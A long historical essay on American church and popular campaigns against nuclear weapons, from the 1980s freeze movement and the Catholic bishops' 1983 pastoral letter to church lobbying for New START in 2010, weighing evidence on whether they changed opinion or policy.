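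The argument about incentives was the strongest. The Soviet Union had already deployed hundreds of SS-20 missiles, while NATO's new missiles had not arrived, so a freeze that spring would have left the SS-20s in place and given Moscow little reason to remove them. The religious argument was weaker, because a government can sign an agreement with an opponent it considers evil, and Reagan was trying to do so himself.

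But his audience had good reason to think the Soviet government was evil, because it imprisoned believers. *Hot Words in the Cold War*, an admiring account in Christian History, attributes the speech to Reagan's conviction that a Christian must denounce such a system. It reports that Anatoly Sharansky, then in a Soviet labour camp, jumped for joy at the news and tapped it in Morse code to the other inmates.

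Evangelicals disagreed about the freeze. Jerry Falwell, a Baptist television preacher, led the Moral Majority, which campaigned for school prayer and against abortion, but he called defeating the freeze more important than either. In full-page newspaper advertisements he mocked "freezeniks" and "unilateral disarmers", and asked readers to fill in a ballot on whether to trust the Soviets. According to Scheer's newspaper profile, *The Prophet of 'Worldly Methods'*, Falwell also believed in a prophecy of Armageddon in which the Russians would be destroyed. Facing South's *The Appeal of the New Right* (1984) reports that he expected to raise $100 million in 1983 and sent over three and a half million letters to potential supporters late that summer. He also asked followers to disrupt a fundraising broadcast for "pro-nuclear freeze" Democrats, in a message quoted in Christianity Today's *Moral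 Majority Disrupts the Democratic Party Telethon*.

Billy Graham, the best-known evangelist in the country, was a friend of Reagan's but had called for disarmament since the late 1970s. Maar counts him among the freeze's supporters. In 1982 he attended a Soviet peace conference in Moscow, where he preached obedience to the authorities. Several prominent evangelicals accused him of letting the Soviets use him.

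Concern about nuclear arms was the top religious news story of 1982, according to Christianity Today's *Falwell Wants Southern Baptists to Sever Their Liberal Schools* (1983). In May 1983, more than 2,000 evangelicals met in Pasadena, California, to hear every side of the argument. The Presbyterian church that Reagan had attended in Los Angeles was one of the meeting's sponsors.

Most evangelicals supported a freeze, although Falwell and the president opposed it. A Gallup poll published in July 1983, four months after the Orlando speech, found that they favoured one by about three to one, much like other Americans. Maar also takes a drop of nearly $7 million in contributions to Falwell's church in 1982 as a sign that his message was failing, but there was a deep recession that year, and his fundraising targets for 1983 hardly suggest a collapse. Whatever their views on the freeze, most evangelicals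 voted for Reagan in 1984.

### The White House campaign and the charge of Soviet control

White House officials took the freeze's religious support seriously. In April 1982 Red Cavaney, who worked on relations with outside groups, wrote that activist clergy and churchgoers gave the movement a "moral weight" critical to its local success. He advised against mocking people whose views were based on morality, and suggested recruiting evangelical broadcasters to answer the Catholic bishops. He assumed that "virtually all" evangelicals would side with the administration.

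Officials also looked for an issue that would divide the freeze's religious supporters and chose abortion. Republicans had lost seven percent of the Catholic vote between the 1980 and 1982 elections. An anonymous memo in December 1982 warned of deeper losses in 1984 and proposed using "THE ABORTION ISSUE" to take the initiative from the bishops. In Orlando, Reagan spoke at length about abortion and school prayer before he mentioned the freeze. That fits this plan, but he often spoke about both subjects anyway.

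According to a memo in the Reagan Library, Reagan said at a press conference in November 1982 that there was "no question about foreign agents" who had helped to instigate the freeze movement. He cited *Reader's Digest*, which had published Barron's article *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*. Barron accepted that most of the movement's supporters were patriotic and sensible, but claimed that Soviet agents had manipulated it to "an amazing degree".

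The FBI found that the Soviets were trying to influence the American antiwar movement. Edward O'Malley, the bureau's head of counterintelligence, told a congressional committee that KGB officers had instructed their contacts to give the movement "serious attention". He added that the U.S. Peace Council, a Communist front, had helped organise the June march. But according to Time's *The KGB*, O'Malley also said that the KGB had not manipulated the movement "significantly". An FBI report declassified in March 1983 reached the same conclusion.

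By then some officials were retreating to a smaller claim. In *Presidential Press Conference*, deGraffenreid (1983), a National Security Council official, advised in January against having the president say any more and described Reagan's position as a "careful and limited statement that there is influence". Reagan had in fact said that foreign agents helped create the movement. He also said that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was the first to propose a freeze, in February 1981, but Forsberg and the religious groups had published the "Call" ten months earlier.

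### Whether the protest changed policy

Wittner argues that the freeze and its allies abroad turned Reagan from a nuclear buildup to disarmament and also influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, and that this combined pressure produced the arms treaties of the following decade. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf provides a way to test this in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998). He describes three ways protest can affect arms control. It can make officials fear losing an election, help critics in Congress and other elites form a coalition, or provide ideas that officials adopt for their own purposes.

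There is good evidence that officials feared the freeze. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, led a group from several departments that sent officials around the country to speak against it. He recalled the freeze as a "partisan political threat" that could have affected the 1984 election. In April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and told protesters, "I'm with you."

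It is harder to say how far Reagan's views changed. He had disliked nuclear weapons for decades, and Peterson notes that in 1945 Reagan belonged to a group that wanted to abolish them. Protest may have led him to voice an old belief. Nor was his new tone consistent, since he gave the "evil empire" speech eleven months later. Better evidence for Wittner's argument comes from the memoirs of George Shultz, the secretary of state. Shultz recalled Reagan saying in the autumn of 1983 that if "arms control remains an issue", perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan himself linked the idea to political pressure. But by then the largest protests were in Europe, and he had just watched the television film about nuclear war, which left him "greatly depressed".

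The freeze had some success in Congress. In December 1982 the House and Senate held up production money for the MX missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history and credited the freeze, although Congress also still had doubts about where to base the missile. But in May 1983, the same month that it passed the freeze resolution, the House released $625 million for the MX. Several moderate Democrats voted for the money after Reagan promised to be more flexible in arms talks. In 1985 Congress limited the deployment to 50 missiles. Legislators could please freeze supporters with a resolution and then bargain over the weapons separately.

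By then Reagan had found a popular answer to the freeze. On 23 March 1983 he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had written to him the previous July that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to the freeze's supporters. SDI also promised safety from nuclear war, and it did not require trusting the Soviets. Peterson and Maar both think it took away much of the campaign's momentum. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, and Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. The freeze did not decide the election, but Reagan's victory removed the threat that had worried McFarlane. By the end of that year, three years before the INF Treaty, the campaign had used up its money and volunteers, according to Kemper.

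### The zero option

The treaty itself owed more to an earlier proposal. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel NATO's new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and similar missiles. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who opposed most arms control, was the main advocate of this "zero option". He expected the Soviets to refuse it, which would let NATO deploy its missiles and blame Moscow. Reagan liked it because it was simple and abolished weapons. In July 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart worked out a compromise that would have let both sides keep some missiles, but Washington rejected it.

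European protest very probably made the zero option more attractive to Reagan. He announced it about five weeks after the Bonn rally, and Kemper cites the peace activist and scholar David Cortright, who calls the proposal a way of co-opting the movement's demands. The American freeze campaign deserves much less credit. In March 1982, four months after Reagan's offer, 43 percent of Americans in a *Newsweek* poll had still not heard of the campaign.

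Protest does not explain why the Soviets accepted an offer they had earlier refused. Defenders of NATO's policy credit the deployment. In 1981 Moscow would have been giving up existing missiles in exchange for planned ones, but by 1987 NATO had hundreds in place, including Pershing IIs that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. This argument is serious, but it does not explain the timing. The Soviets walked out of the talks when the first missiles arrived in November 1983, and they made no concession for more than a year.

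The Soviet position changed after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race and improve relations with the West. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal on intermediate-range missiles also restrict SDI. The two governments signed the INF Treaty that December, and the Soviet Union gave up about twice as many missiles as the United States.

Wittner replies that the Western peace movement had influenced Gorbachev too. In 1988 Gorbachev told *The Washington Post* that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of various groups. He was speaking to an American newspaper after signing the treaty, and had good reason to be generous. But he also met Western campaigners often, and in 1985 he temporarily stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the Americans, as campaigners had urged. The campaigners probably reinforced a policy he had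 other strong reasons to adopt.

Protest may have mattered most by making the zero option hard to withdraw. In 1987 Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger criticised the deal because it would remove missiles they thought Europe needed. But Western governments had spent six years telling anxious voters that zero was their goal, so they could hardly refuse once Gorbachev agreed. Kemper makes a similarly modest claim that the freeze strengthened an anti-nuclear consensus, which helped make the treaty possible. Wittner gives the peace movement most of the credit, which is more than the evidence supports.

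### The churches' share

*Sojourners* goes further than Wittner with the title *Christians Ended the Arms Race Once*. The evidence for the churches' influence is strongest for the beginning of the campaign. Three of the four groups that published the "Call" were religious, and the first large state campaign started in a Unitarian network. Without these religious groups, Forsberg would have needed another way to reach people outside peace groups. Clergy also made Reagan's charge of Soviet manipulation less believable, since few Americans saw Methodists and Presbyterians as Soviet agents.

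A separate effect of the churches on public opinion is much harder to find. Evangelicals favoured the freeze about as strongly as everyone else, even though their best-known political leader and President Reagan both campaigned against it. That suggests people were responding mainly to fear of war and to the freeze proposal itself. Doctors, scientists, a television film and Reagan's early talk of limited nuclear war added to that fear.

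The clearest sign of religious influence on officials is the concern about Catholic voters in the White House memos. That concern led officials to look for ways to divide Catholics, but there is no record that it changed a weapons decision. The churches were linked to the INF Treaty mostly through the European protests. As quoted by Wittner, Gorbachev's list of influences includes doctors, scientists, ecologists and antiwar organisations, but no churches.

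The churches outlasted the freeze campaign, whose organisation ran short of money and public attention and merged with SANE in 1987. In 1986 the United Methodists went well beyond the freeze and rejected nuclear deterrence altogether.

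## The American Catholic bishops' letter of 1983 and its measured effects

While activists were putting the freeze on ballots, the American Catholic bishops were writing a much more detailed argument about nuclear weapons. They approved the letter in May 1983, after two and a half years and three drafts. National surveys taken before and after its publication allow a rare test of religious influence.

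### Three drafts and a vote

After their general meeting in November 1980, the bishops appointed a committee of five to write the letter. Joseph Bernardin, who became archbishop of Chicago during the work, chaired the committee. One member, John O'Connor, had been the Navy's chief of chaplains. Another, Thomas Gumbleton of Detroit, had helped found the American branch of Pax Christi. Fahey (2022), in *Bishop Thomas Gumbleton and Pax Christi USA's Contribution*, traces the letter partly to that group's activities in the 1970s. J. Bryan Hehir, a priest who advised the bishops on foreign policy, did most of the drafting, with help from Bruce Russett, a political scientist at Yale.

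The bishops' committee questioned serving and former officials, military officers, scholars and protesters. Administration officials told the bishops that they hoped to keep any nuclear exchange limited but were prepared to retaliate massively. They also agreed that in a large exchange, attacks on purely military targets would kill almost as many people as deliberate attacks on cities. The bishops included these admissions in the final letter, and the admissions probably damaged the government's case more than any theological argument did.

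The bishops sent out the first draft for comment in June 1982. Clare Boothe Luce, a former ambassador who sat on the board of a Catholic peace centre, asked the White House what it thought. The reply that officials prepared in July for William Clark, the national security adviser, is in the Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*. The officials complained that the draft ignored Reagan's arms proposals and misunderstood American strategy, which did not target Soviet civilians "as such". They also thought a promise not to use nuclear weapons first might persuade Moscow that it could safely invade Western Europe. Apart from first use, however, they found the bishops' position "remarkably consistent with current U.S. policy".

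Some bishops criticized the second draft when they debated it in November 1982. Philip Hannan, who had objected to the Second Vatican Council's chapter on war in 1965, wanted to scrap it and publish statements by John Paul II instead. According to Christianity Today's *The Bishops Debate the Bomb* (1982), he said the document ignored the sufferings of people under communism, could undercut Reagan's arms talks and would draw the bishops into the next presidential campaign. Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* reported that Cardinal John Krol of Philadelphia, who favoured disarmament, wanted a clearer statement of a nation's right to resist aggression. In January 1983, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Harm Than Good* accused the bishops of joining a "unilateral disarmament movement" and raised concerns about the effect on Catholics in uniform.

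On 18 and 19 January 1983, American bishops met representatives of several European bishops' conferences at the Vatican. Many of the Europeans came from countries whose defence relied on the threat of first use of nuclear weapons, and the French had already sent the Americans a response to the first draft. Vatican officials wanted readers to be able to tell binding principles from the Americans' own judgments, and the bishops marked the difference repeatedly in the final text. *Complot contre les évêques?* (2010) examines the Reagan administration's concurrent effort to enlist the Vatican's help. This lobbying may have changed little, since the Europeans had enough reasons of their own to object.

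In the third draft, the committee replaced a call to "halt" new nuclear weapons with a call to "curb" them. Administration officials praised the draft, which was awkward for bishops who did not want to seem to have yielded to the White House. At their final meeting in Chicago, from 1 to 3 May, the bishops restored "halt" and approved the letter by 238 votes to 9.

### What the bishops argued

The bishops ruled out attacks on cities, even in retaliation after an enemy had destroyed American ones. They wrote that no Christian could rightfully carry out orders "deliberately aimed at killing non-combatants", which helps explain why the Army's leaders worried about obedience.

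The bishops also could not imagine a situation in which starting a nuclear war would be right, however small the weapons. They based this judgment on a forecast by expert witnesses, who had told them that commanders in battle would probably lose control, use more and more weapons and attack targets that were not military. Since nobody could be sure of preventing this, the bishops thought the risk too great. They knew that NATO relied on first use, so they asked it to move towards a no-first-use policy while building up other defences, and accepted that this would take time.

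A government might instead answer a nuclear attack with a few weapons aimed at military targets. The bishops did not forbid this outright, but they asked whether leaders would know what was happening, whether they could make precise decisions under pressure, and whether even a "limited" war would kill millions. They placed the burden of proof on anyone who thought such a war could stay limited.

The National Conference of Catholic Bishops also did not think that aiming at military targets settled the moral question. It cited estimates that American planners had identified 60 military targets in Moscow alone. The bishops wrote that it would be "perverted" to justify killing a million people because they happened to live near such targets. They thought the unintended deaths would usually be out of proportion to any good, whereas Paul Ramsey had hoped that sparing cities would make a nuclear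 war morally possible.

If nearly every use of nuclear weapons was wrong, it was unclear how a government could justify keeping them. The bishops relied on John Paul II, who had told the United Nations in June 1982 that deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards disarmament, though not as an end in itself. They gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance. The United States could keep nuclear weapons only to prevent others from using theirs. It could not plan to fight a long nuclear war or win one, and it should have enough weapons to deter an attack without seeking superiority. It also had to judge every new weapon by whether it made disarmament more likely.

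On these grounds, the bishops opposed weapons that were vulnerable to attack but accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, because such weapons seemed useful mainly for striking first. They added in a note that several experts put the MX and the Pershing II in this class. They asked for deep cuts on both sides, a complete test ban and the removal of short-range nuclear weapons. Bishop Matthiesen had asked weapons workers to resign. The letter did not repeat his request, but in it the bishops promised support to those who left for reasons of conscience and guidance to those who stayed.

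### Critics on both sides

The bishops asked in the letter whether a nation may "threaten what it may never do", but did not answer. They forbade any intention to kill innocent people and doubted that any nuclear attack could be right. Yet they let the government keep weapons that deter only because an enemy thinks the government might use them. William O'Brien, a just war scholar, complained that they had left the question in "a centimeter of ambiguity".

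In "Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age", which more than a hundred prominent lay Catholics signed, the Catholic writer Michael Novak tried to remove the bishops' ambiguity about whether nuclear weapons could ever be used. He rejected bluffing and argued that deterrence works only if a government is really ready to use its weapons, within the narrowest possible limits. His position is more consistent than the bishops', but it requires confidence in limits that they had good reason to doubt. The bishops' large majority probably depended on leaving the question open, because forbidding all use would have amounted to condemning deterrence, which the pope had just accepted, and approving some uses would have driven away the pacifists.

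Albert Wohlstetter, a leading nuclear strategist, replied to the bishops in *Commentary* in June 1983. He thought that accurate modern weapons could destroy military targets while sparing most civilians, and that the bishops were discouraging work on a more humane kind of deterrence. Greater accuracy would reduce the deaths from any single explosion. But the bishops had already pointed out that many accurate weapons used together would still kill enormous numbers of people, and that leaders who trusted such weapons might be more willing to use them.

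George Weigel, a Catholic writer on just war, made a more fundamental objection in 1987. He charged the bishops with the "virtual abandonment" of a Catholic tradition, defended by John Courtney Murray, that understood peace as a just political order. On this view, the bishops should have begun with the conflict between free and totalitarian states rather than with the weapons. A critic writing in Crisis Magazine after the fall of the Berlin Wall thought events had proved this right, since the danger of war had receded while nearly all the weapons remained. Weigel later argued that the collapse of communism had been the way out of the nuclear danger.

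Political change in Moscow did come before the deep cuts, as these critics say. But nobody could have counted on Gorbachev in 1983, and the bishops worried about what might happen before any such change. The peaceful end of the Cold War does not show that the risk of nuclear war was small.

The interviews in Crisis Magazine's *Bishops in the Dark* raised doubts about how well the bishops understood what they had signed. Bishop Edward O'Donnell of St. Louis was puzzled by the term "hard target kill capability", which described the weapons the letter opposed. The bishops had evidently relied heavily on Hehir and the committee, but the letter's argument could still be sound even if many of them could not have written it.

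Pacifists objected that the letter accepted too much. The bishops acknowledged in it that some of them wanted a "prophetic challenge" to deterrence and feared that others would use even a conditional acceptance to justify building more weapons. Clark's staff had already given grounds for this fear by describing the first draft as close to existing policy.

### Bishops in Europe and Methodists at home

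About a dozen other national bishops' conferences soon published statements, according to *L’Église catholique et la politique de défense au début des années 1980*. The West German bishops issued a letter in April 1983 and the French bishops issued one in November. Both were more permissive than the American letter.

The West German bishops did not join the call for no first use, and the French bishops accepted their country's nuclear force by distinguishing between threatening to use a weapon and using it. Both also wrote more bluntly about the Soviet Union than the Americans did. In passages quoted in Crisis Magazine's *Betraying the Bishops*, the West Germans traced the conflict chiefly to the communist doctrine of world revolution. The French wrote that the Church "has never preached unilateral disarmament" and that such disarmament could encourage an aggressor.

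All three conferences shared the same moral principles and the same pope. But NATO's plans for defending West Germany included first use, and France's smaller force deterred mainly by threatening cities. Each country's bishops allowed the policy that their own defence depended on. The Americans could reject first use more easily, since the tank battle it was meant to deter would take place in Europe.

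The United Methodist bishops in the United States went further than the Catholics. They held public hearings in 1985 and published *In Defense of Creation* in 1986. They argued that deterrence depends on leaders staying perfectly rational while living in terror of annihilation, which fallible people cannot do forever. They concluded that the churches must no longer bless deterrence, "even as a temporary warrant" for keeping nuclear weapons. They also opposed Reagan's planned missile shield, which they thought might tempt either side to strike first.

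The Methodist bishops accepted "interim possession" of nuclear weapons for a strictly limited time while the nuclear powers disarmed together, which in practice was not far from what the Catholic bishops had allowed. Mark Tooley, a conservative Methodist who attended the hearings as a student, is therefore unfair when he claims in Religion News Service's *Mainliners’ wrongheaded push for American disarmament* that they effectively called for unilateral disarmament. Ramsey wrote a whole book against the Methodist document, and the pacifist Stanley Hauerwas, who wrote the book's epilogue, was no more satisfied with the document. A commission of the Episcopal diocese of Washington was more candid than the Methodist bishops in 1987, when it called keeping nuclear weapons for deterrence "morally acceptable" because it saw no better way to make war less likely.

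### What the surveys found

The Catholic bishops wrote that their task was to help form a public opinion that would resist nuclear war as an instrument of policy. They also credited scientists and physicians with much of the new public awareness of the danger, so a change in opinion after May 1983 was not necessarily the bishops' doing.

Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, used the General Social Survey to look for a separate effect on Catholics. In most years, its interviewers asked a new sample of Americans whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on "the military, armaments and defense". They did so in early 1983, before the bishops voted in Chicago, and again in early 1984. Greeley reported in the *National Catholic Reporter* in April 1985 that the share of Catholics answering "too much" had risen by about 20 percentage points. Protestants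 had seen the same news and the same television film about nuclear war, but their answers had not changed in the same way.

In *Religious Elites and Public Opinion*, the political scientist Kenneth Wald re-examined the figures and checked whether Catholics had simply become more liberal. He found that their views on other kinds of government spending had hardly changed. The rise was also strongest among devout Catholics, whom earlier studies had mostly found to be more nationalistic than lapsed ones. Catholics were the largest denomination in the country but had made up only about one percent of American conscientious objectors in the two world wars.

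The survey question did not mention nuclear weapons, however, so it was a poor match for the letter. Wald defends using it by arguing that nuclear weapons are part of military spending and that the bishops were hostile to arms spending in general. But the bishops also wanted stronger conventional defences so that NATO could give up first use of nuclear weapons, and a Catholic who followed that advice might have favoured a larger military budget.

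The survey's designers created another difficulty in 1984 by testing new wordings. They asked a third of the sample the original question, another third about "national defense" and the rest about "strengthening national defense". Greeley used only the answers to the original question. A third of some 1,500 people would have included only about 120 Catholics, so chance alone could have moved his 1984 figure by about nine points in either direction. Wald found that people answered the "national defense" version the same way as the original, so he combined the two groups, which changed the percentages only slightly.

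Henry Kenski and William Lockwood found a significant difference between Catholics and Protestants only with the original wording, and concluded that the two groups did not really differ. Wald replied that the original question was more precise. That is a reasonable defence, but a real change in Catholic opinion should also have shown up when interviewers used a slightly different phrase. There was probably some rise, but its size is less certain than Greeley's figure suggests.

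Any effect the letter had on Catholic opinion did not last long. In a 1985 Gallup poll, Catholics were only five points more likely than Protestants to think the country spent too much on its military, about the same gap as before the letter.

Four years after the letter appeared, less than a third of Catholics told researchers that they knew of it. In U.S. Catholic's *Bombs away* (1988), Jim Castelli, who wrote a book about the letter, calls this figure misleading. He cites a University of Notre Dame study from 1983, when publicity was at its peak, in which 92 percent of Catholics supported a nuclear freeze by both superpowers. In Gallup's polls between 1982 and 1984, Catholic support ranged from 70 to 84 percent. Castelli attributes the difference to the letter, but the Notre Dame researchers surveyed active parishioners, who may already have differed from other Catholics. He also says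 that bishops often take positions that most Catholics hold, and the article concludes that Catholics held the letter's views well before it appeared. If so, the popularity of those views is weak evidence that the letter persuaded anyone.

Wald suggests that by 1987 some Catholics may have absorbed the bishops' ideas without knowing their source. This could well have happened, but nobody can measure it. He also cites two studies, one of them an experiment, in which knowing that the letter's message came from the bishops made people neither more nor less likely to accept it. The bishops' authority seems to have mattered less than the attention they attracted, which faded quickly.

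### Bishops, pulpits and classrooms

The bishops told priests and other parish workers that the letter "will be known by the faithful only as well as you know it". While the bishops were still drafting it, the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann had told Time that its long-term effect would be minimal if they left it in a file cabinet.

A survey in the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, found that only 10 percent of parishioners had learned of the letter from the pulpit, even though their bishop, Walter Sullivan, was a well-known opponent of nuclear weapons. In a national survey in 1989, 28 percent of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, about the same as among Protestants and the lowest figure for any of six political issues. The figures for abortion, homelessness and sexual behaviour were all above 70 percent. Disarmament may have seemed less urgent by 1989 because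 the Cold War was ending, but that cannot explain the Richmond figure.

The national conference was partly to blame. One of its officials, cited by Wald, said it acted as a clearing house for information and gave parishes no programme or guidelines for discussing the letter. IKV in the Netherlands had done almost the opposite with its local groups. The letter was also hard to preach. A priest could state the Church's teaching on abortion in a sentence, but to explain this letter he had to distinguish rules from forecasts and tell a congregation that included veterans and defence workers that they were free to disagree with much of it.

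Schools gave the letter more attention. Catholic educators planned to include it in courses for about three million pupils, and some 125 colleges were developing programmes on it. Matthew Murphy, a former Air Force officer who worked for the government's arms control agency, complained in Crisis Magazine that the people teaching the letter were turning it into a case for pacifism. One Chicago high school barred military recruiters, citing its own peace efforts, although the bishops had written respectfully of military service. Students at a Catholic academy in White Plains, New York, joined protest marches. Some church officials noted that many Catholics wrongly believed the bishops wanted the United States to disarm alone.

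The pattern Murphy describes is plausible, although he chose his examples to support his complaint. Because the bishops provided no programme, the teachers who used the letter most probably already cared about disarmament and stressed the parts they agreed with. Activists therefore gained useful teaching material, but the ordinary churchgoers whom the bishops most needed to reach heard little about the letter.

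### Strategists and officials

The letter had a clearer effect on what experts discussed. *Churches and nuclear deterrence*, in *Foreign Affairs*, called a draft the most radical attempt by any American church to set moral standards for the nuclear age. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote about the letter in *The New York Review of Books*. Even Joseph Nye, who doubted that strategists listened to moralists, wrote a book on nuclear ethics. Wohlstetter thought it necessary to answer the bishops because, he wrote, their "moral prestige alone" gave them influence over Catholics and others.

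Strategists whose minds were changed by the letter are hard to find. In 1982, Bundy and three other former officials, including Robert McNamara, called for NATO to consider a policy of no first use. The bishops quoted their article as evidence that nobody could count on keeping a nuclear war limited. So on this question the former officials influenced the bishops, and Bundy's interest in the letter shows only that he had found allies. Wohlstetter's reply shows that he feared the bishops' influence on other people. The Carnegie Council credits the letter with helping to shape public debate, which is about as much as this evidence can support.

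Officials in the Reagan administration took the bishops seriously enough to write to them repeatedly. In January 1983 Clark assured Bernardin that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such. The following month, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Congress that the administration would under no circumstances use nuclear weapons "deliberately for the purpose of destroying populations". The bishops' final letter contains a rule in nearly the same words. Weinberger's staff may well have been responding to the bishops' drafts, and having the promise in public was useful.

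But the promise described a policy that already existed, as Clark's staff had explained in July 1982. It also protected fewer people than it seemed to. Clark told Bernardin that the United States would still threaten Soviet war industry, much of which was in cities. He argued that if Washington exempted cities, the Soviets would move more of their war industry into them.

No known record shows officials cancelling a weapon or changing a target because of the letter. NATO kept the option of first use. Congress funded the MX, and the United States deployed the Pershing II in West Germany, despite the bishops' objections to weapons of that kind. White House officials feared that Reagan would lose Catholic votes because of the bishops. But Eugene Kennedy, a psychologist and former priest, had told Time that nobody could "deliver a Catholic vote on anything any more", and the surveys suggest he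 was right. The bishops could not credibly threaten politicians with losing an election over nuclear weapons.

The two best-known members of the committee had very different careers afterwards. O'Connor became archbishop of New York in 1984 and then a cardinal, while Gumbleton was still an auxiliary bishop when he retired. The letter may not explain the difference, because O'Connor's other conservative views also appealed to John Paul II. But a younger bishop comparing the two men would have had little reason to think that protesting nuclear weapons would help his career.

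In June 1988 the bishops reviewed whether the government was meeting their conditions. They still accepted deterrence, and judged that deploying Reagan's missile shield would fail their moral criteria, though they did not oppose research on it. *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense* (Bullert 1989), a hostile account, reports that the general in charge of the shield complained that the bishops had not asked his organisation for information. Bernardin replied that the committee had spent most of a day with administration officials.

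Pax Christi, which by then had more than sixty bishops as members, wanted the conference to condemn deterrence outright. Archbishop Joseph Ryan, who was responsible for Catholics in the armed forces, argued that if the government had followed the bishops' advice in 1983 and stopped deploying new weapons, it would never have obtained the INF Treaty. Because the bishops had never stated how quickly disarmament had to proceed for deterrence to remain acceptable, the government could keep relying on nuclear weapons for years without clearly breaking their conditions.

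## From the end of the Cold War to the ban treaty and after, 1988–2026

The American bishops had set no timetable for disarmament, and for a few years after the INF Treaty they had little need of one because the superpowers were already cutting their arsenals. The two countries signed START I in 1991. That autumn President George H. W. Bush began withdrawing most of the short-range nuclear weapons that the United States kept abroad, and by the end of the decade the world had about half as many warheads as at the peak in 1986. The end of the Cold War explains most of these cuts, but it also removed the fear that had brought people to church meetings about the bomb.

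### Why American churches lost influence

In *Let's Take Religious Nuclear Opposition to the Next Level* (2010), Thistlethwaite, a minister, writes that American religious groups did very little about nuclear weapons in the 1990s. Thistlethwaite saw a revival after the attacks of September 2001, when Americans began to worry about terrorists with a nuclear bomb, but it produced mostly joint statements by leaders of different faiths. In a 2025 YouGov poll that Letman (2026) cites, 69 percent of Americans said that nuclear weapons make the world more dangerous. But few people vote on the issue, so senators can safely ignore public opinion about it.

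The churches that had done most for the freeze were also shrinking. Mainline Protestants fell from more than a quarter of American adults in the early 1970s to about 11 percent by 2024. By the 1990s evangelicals outnumbered them and had become the electoral base of the Republican Party. The evangelical share later fell too, but a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and therefore some Republican votes. The party's most loyal Christian voters tended to be more hawkish than Catholics or mainline Protestants. In 1986, the year the Methodist bishops rejected deterrence, the National Association of Evangelicals published guidelines supporting Reagan's shift to defensive weapons. Party loyalty probably mattered more than theology, since evangelicals had favoured a freeze by three to one three years earlier.

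A believer inside the government could still change policy. Mark Hatfield, the Republican senator whose 1979 amendment had helped inspire the freeze, was a Baptist who had walked through the ruins of Hiroshima as a young naval officer. In 1992 he co-sponsored a law that stopped American nuclear tests for nine months and strictly limited any that followed. Bush disliked the law but signed it because it was part of a spending bill he wanted. President Clinton then extended the pause. Hatfield's faith clearly influenced him, but the timing also helped, because Russia had already stopped testing.

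Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996. The Catholic bishops and the National Council of Churches supported it, as did a large majority of the public in polls. Senate Republicans left it without a hearing for two years, then called a vote at less than two weeks' notice. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona had quietly organised the opposition, while the treaty's supporters had no campaign ready. Kennedy had settled the armed services' doubts before the Senate voted on the 1963 treaty, but in 1999 the directors of the weapons laboratories told senators about their own doubts. In 2026 the Holy See was still asking governments to bring the treaty into force, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See renews call for ratification of Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

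### New START and its price

The churches did better in 2010, when President Obama needed the Senate's approval for New START. The treaty cut the number of long-range warheads each side could deploy by about 30 percent and restored inspections, which had lapsed the year before. On 7 December Bishop Howard Hubbard, speaking for the Catholic bishops, and Leith Anderson, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, appealed together for ratification (USCCB, *Catholic Bishops, Evangelicals Call for Ratification of New Start Treaty*, 2010). Reagan had given his speech against the freeze to Anderson's association. The Two Futures Project, a group of younger evangelicals who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, hosted their press conference (Hubbard, *Press Conference Remarks by Bishop Hubbard on New START Treaty*, 2010).

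Both men spoke of the sanctity of life, but they also used arguments that a Republican senator could repeat. Anderson pointed out that military leaders supported the treaty, and that without inspections the armed forces would have to plan for the worst case at great expense. USCCB's *Letter to U.S. Senate Urging Ratification of New START Treaty* (2010) described the bishops as "pastors and teachers, not technical experts", which kept them out of the kind of dispute about strategy they had entered in 1983.

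The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. Ploughshares' *Fresh Security Consensus Trounces Cold War Politics in New START Victory* gives some of the credit to work with Catholic, Protestant and Jewish groups in key states. It quotes a Senate staff member who thought the grassroots campaign had "neutralized the right-wing efforts in home states". Ploughshares, a foundation that funds such campaigns, had an interest in concluding that they worked. Inter Press Service also reported that church-based groups had mobilised their supporters to press undecided senators.

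*New Start Treaty* (2010), by the Council for a Livable World, another group that lobbied for the treaty, leaves out the churches. It credits the military, former Republican officials such as James Baker, and Senators John Kerry and Richard Lugar. The sequence of events fits this account better. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* reports that the decisive Republicans announced their support only after the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the defense secretary had endorsed the treaty again in the last two days.

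One of the 13 Republicans was Scott Brown of Massachusetts. His state's Catholic bishops had written to him in November, according to the Archdiocese of Baltimore's *Religious leaders urge Senate to ratify arms treaty to make world safer*. But Brown was facing re-election in a strongly Democratic state, so he had good reason to vote for the treaty even without their letter. No senator is known to have switched because of a church. At most, the evangelicals' support helped Republicans defend their votes to critics at home.

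The government paid heavily for those votes. Kyl had made clear that his position depended on the budget for the plants and laboratories that maintain American warheads. The White House promised $80 billion over a decade and in November added another $5 billion, according to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*. Kyl still voted no, but both senators from Tennessee, home of the Y-12 uranium plant, voted in favour. Kristensen, in *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward*, also counts well over $100 billion for new missiles and bombers, and notes that the treaty did not require either country to destroy any warheads.

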